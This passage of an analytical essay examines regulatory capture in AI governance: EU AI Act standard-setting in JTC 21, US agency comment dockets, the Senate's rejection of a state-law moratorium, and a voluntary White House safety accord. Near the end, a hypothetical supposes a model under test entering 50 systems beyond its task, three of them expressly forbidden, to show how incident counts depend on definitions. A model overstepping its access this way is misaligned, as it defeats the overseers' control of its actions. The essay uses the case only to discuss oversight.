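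### Expertise, attendance and influence

The Commission's main answer to the campaigners is that writing standards requires people who know how AI systems work, and many of those people work for companies. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The Commission says that firms that provide AI systems could not take part if JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups.

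This is a good argument for giving companies seats, but not for hiding whom the experts work for, since an engineer's knowledge is just as useful when everyone knows her employer. In the hiring example, engineers can say how to measure the gap between older and younger applicants and what it would cost to narrow it, but not how large a gap society should accept. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark make the more general argument that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, while rules that industry writes for itself have a democratic deficit. They propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, which would let elected officials decide how large a gap is acceptable.

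Attendance at committee meetings does not prove influence. A member of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did any writing. A few diligent outsiders can have considerable influence in a group that small, and civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference. Small Business Standards also chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

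Better evidence would be a series of drafts in which a requirement grew weaker, with a record of who proposed each change and the reasons they gave. Suppose an early draft capped the gap at one point, a provider's employee proposed letting companies choose their own limit, and the final text adopted her wording although no one had shown that the cap was unworkable. If this happened repeatedly and the results weakened the Act's protection of rights, it would come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Removing the cap because no reliable test existed would not be evidence of capture.

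Outsiders could make part of this comparison for a related text, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, because its drafts were public. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. This finding doesn't show why the code changed. For JTC 21's standards, outsiders cannot yet establish even whether the text has become weaker or stronger.

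### What the Commission's review can catch

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. For the final review, the Commission will use a checklist that requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to have reproducible tests. If applied strictly, the checklist should rule out a standard that lets the hiring company pick any limit it likes.

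It would not show the officials whether the cap should be one point or five. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Its review therefore works best when a standard contradicts the Act, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, and worst when the Act is vague. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, but they would face the same difficulty.

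Anyone may comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry before the national bodies vote. Readers can then see the cap, but not the earlier drafts or who argued for the change. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July, and in August the Commission answered that it did not hold the documents. The Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter that the EU's Court of Justice had recognized a public interest in access to approved standards but had not decided whether that interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, because drafts have no legal effect and disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

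The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration by the Commission and judged its review of the standards meaningful, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her finding counts against the claim that nobody supervises JTC 21, though she did not assess whether any standard was too weak.

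### Late standards and a later deadline

The Commission had wanted the standards to be ready in 2025. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any for the AI Act and was worried about the delay. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and without standards, companies would have had to interpret words like "acceptable" for themselves.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* says the proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, sets fixed dates instead. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*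 (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology firms of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and the longest dispute they described lasted as long as it did partly because other members refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood. Companies also face legal uncertainty without standards, so wanting more time does not by itself show bad faith.

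The fixed dates change the incentives for members of JTC 21. Under the Commission's proposal, they could have delayed the law by working slowly. Now slow work gains them nothing unless legislators postpone the duties again, which seems more plausible after they have done it once.

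## American AI policy with and without public attention

Most American agencies post proposed rules online with the comments they receive, so outsiders can read much of what JTC 21 would keep private. American AI policy also ranges from technical consultations that few voters have heard of to a Senate vote that made national news. If Levine and Forrence are right, organized interests should do well in the consultations and badly in the vote.

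### Who sends evidence to the agencies

When an agency plans a rule or wants advice, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can send written comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by sending officials large amounts of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for eight AI terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets at ten agencies, all closely related to AI and followed by some official response, such as guidance or a white paper. They do not list the dockets by name, so readers can't tell how many were proposed rules and how many were only requests for information. One of their statistical models includes 26 dockets instead of 40.

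The dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 because they were under two pages long, then removed duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and sorted the commenters into six types.

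Businesses sent 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group, but cited less than every other kind of organization. The table applies the researchers' ratios to their estimate of about four citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Rate relative to business | Citations in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
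| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who produced 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

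These results count against the idea that individual companies overwhelm agencies with citations. They are weaker evidence about industry as a whole, because trade associations represent companies and cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Holding comment length constant also leaves out part of Wagner's concern, since a company that sends long comments to many dockets supplies a lot of material even if it cites little per page.

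Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", experts who widen a decision-maker's choices. Citation counts can't establish that, because an advocacy group could cite forty papers that all support the same option. Tran and colleagues concede that their data do not record which options a comment supports.

The study's cut for length also matters for Levine and Forrence's theory. It removed 76 percent of the comments. Individuals wrote about four-fifths of the removed comments, and they are the closest thing in the dockets to an attentive public. The study therefore mostly compares organized groups with one another.

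### Did the agencies listen?

Tran and colleagues did not measure what the comments achieved, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. The best comparison for influence on final rules is an older study, Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

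The two findings are compatible, because a company can cite little and still get the rule it wants. The level of attention also differed. The Yackees' older rules drew about fifty comments each, while the AI dockets averaged about 340 before the researchers removed the short ones. One or two very popular dockets may have raised that average, but few outsiders probably followed the rules the Yackees studied.

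In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied an even more one-sided case, the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for toxic air pollutants. They examined ninety proceedings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. In the AI dockets, by contrast, universities and civil society groups also submitted well-documented arguments. A likely reason is public interest in AI, which attracts researchers and donors, although the agencies and decades also differ.

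Even a well-documented comment may not change a rule. Tran and colleagues summarize Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they did this to build a record they could defend in court. So an agency may discuss a company's comment at length without doing what the company asked.

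Outsiders may have real influence on an agency without capturing it. In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), Susan Webb Yackee reserves the term "capture" for cases where outsiders control an agency's decisions. By that standard, neither her own earlier study nor the one on AI found capture.

### Influence outside the dockets

Companies can also influence policy before an agency opens a docket, and the evidence for this comes mainly from people who watch the process. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Interviewees also described influence over academics (10 interviews), control of the information that reaches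 officials (9), officials' deference to high-status companies (7) and influence over the media (7).

Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all, instead of the strict rules that keep out competitors in Stigler's theory. But most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

The counts show which channels the experts had in mind but don't measure whether those channels work. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Nobody in the sample then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the people who do the lobbying were missing. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy has departed from the public interest.

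### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. When Congress overrides state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, it often puts a federal rule in their place, but this clause offered no replacement. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state AI rules, and other large technology companies lobbied for the clause. Its supporters argued that dozens of conflicting state laws would slow American developers in their competition with China.

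At first the clause benefited from high monitoring costs, even among the legislators voting on it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known the clause was there and would have opposed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress against it, and child-safety groups also campaigned against it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer there, but then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority.

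The idea had more support among senators than the margin suggests, since its backers had been bargaining over the details only days earlier. Once it was going to lose, almost no senator wanted to be recorded voting for it. Levine and Forrence would expect this of officials who think voters are watching.

But Peltzman's theory of competition for support explains the vote on the moratorium nearly as well. Attorneys general have staff whose job is to follow legislation, and the states stood to lose power. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium. Airline deregulation is a better test of Levine and Forrence's theory because the travellers who gained from it were not comparably organized.

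Supporters of pre-emption then tried other routes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the override would apply only to state laws on AI development. In return, leading AI companies would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced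 AI.

The proposed terms had still changed considerably, from ten years with no federal rules to three years with audits. Public attention probably contributed to this, although the sponsors also needed votes from both parties. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible.

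### When an industry wants no rules

Peter Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, pointed out that theories like Stigler's explain which groups are politically strong, but not what those groups want. (He is not the Alfred Kahn who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board.) Small groups can therefore block useful rules as well as obtain harmful ones. Blocking may even be more worthwhile for them, because courts review an agency's decision to act more strictly than its failure to act. He therefore objected to the popular remedy of making it harder for government to pass any rule, because that would help every group that prefers no rules.

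The moratorium was an unusual case of this because its supporters needed Congress to pass a new law, in a public vote, to get fewer rules. A company that only wants to avoid federal regulation needs Congress to do nothing, and inaction seldom produces a roll call that voters can hold against anyone.

Congress has done little, even with the public watching. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September 2026 that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI, but that progress might be slow. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that only one AI measure, on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before the midterms, and called it relatively toothless. Disagreement between the parties and a short calendar could explain the delay even if lobbyists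 had no influence. Still, public attention seems to be more effective at stopping bad proposals than at producing good ones.

### Polls and campaign money

In a Pew poll cited by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. Gallup found in spring 2025 that four in five wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development. But slack depends on salience, which neither poll measures, since a voter can favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

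The R Street Institute treats public worry as a cause of capture. It relies on Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which bootleggers profit from limits on legal alcohol sales that Baptists support on principle. In its account, safety advocates make the moral case for AI regulation, and established companies support it to burden smaller rivals. The companies have a motive because competition has cut quality-adjusted prices for generative AI by about 80 percent since 2023.

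Levine and Forrence's theory can't adequately explain R Street's account if the public can't tell rules that protect people from rules that shield companies from competition. The moratorium is poor evidence for that account, though, because large companies were trying to get rid of state rules. Mandatory audits that a start-up could not afford would fit the account much better.

AI companies and their investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These figures are early pledges and donations, not what either side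 had spent by November.

Campaign spending could defeat a popular position on AI without changing anyone's mind about it. A political committee that dislikes a candidate's AI bill can run advertisements about her record on taxes, and voters who would have liked the bill may never hear of it. A committee's win rate is a poor measure of its power because committees often back candidates who were likely to win anyway. A better test would compare similar races with and without the spending and check whether the advertisements mentioned AI.

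Research on federal agencies also suggests that business keeps an advantage under public pressure. *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns aimed at agencies, found that coalitions did better when they recruited more members of Congress. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public-interest coalitions ran most of the pressure campaigns. A companion study, *Public Pressure*, found that the campaigns concentrated attention on a small portion of policies. Organized money lost the open vote on the moratorium, but that doesn't mean it will lose every fight that voters hear about.

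### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

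The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a list, reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The list gives no date for the auditors to finish.

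The value of the other promises will depend on the standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, does not identify who writes them and mentions neither public drafts nor a comment period. The phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. Agencies must invite comments on binding rules, but that duty does not extend to a company's voluntary promises.

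The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Suppose that during testing a model enters 50 systems that its task did not require, three of which its instructions had expressly forbidden. A company could define "unexpected" as forbidden and report three incidents, or define it as unnecessary and report 50, and few voters will compare the definitions.

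Auditors have noticed the gap. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the profession needs rules. Both writers work in the business, and stricter rules could protect them from cheaper competitors. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. Their commercial interest also gives them a reason to read details that the public will ignore.

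Applying Levine and Forrence's model to the accord is an inference, but it suggests that the companies will meet the published dates, because any journalist can report a missed deadline. It also suggests that they will use their control over the contents to write standards that mostly describe what they already do, with audits that cover little else. The prediction would be wrong if the standards forced companies to change their practices, or if auditors could publish serious failures. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether it was right if the standards stay private.

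Government officials might learn more. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord. They are part of a wider federal effort led by a task force that Clayton chairs. The task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, did not cover new laws or rules, but it started a 120-day period for answering what *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) calls "extremely thorny questions" about how government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' standards are due.
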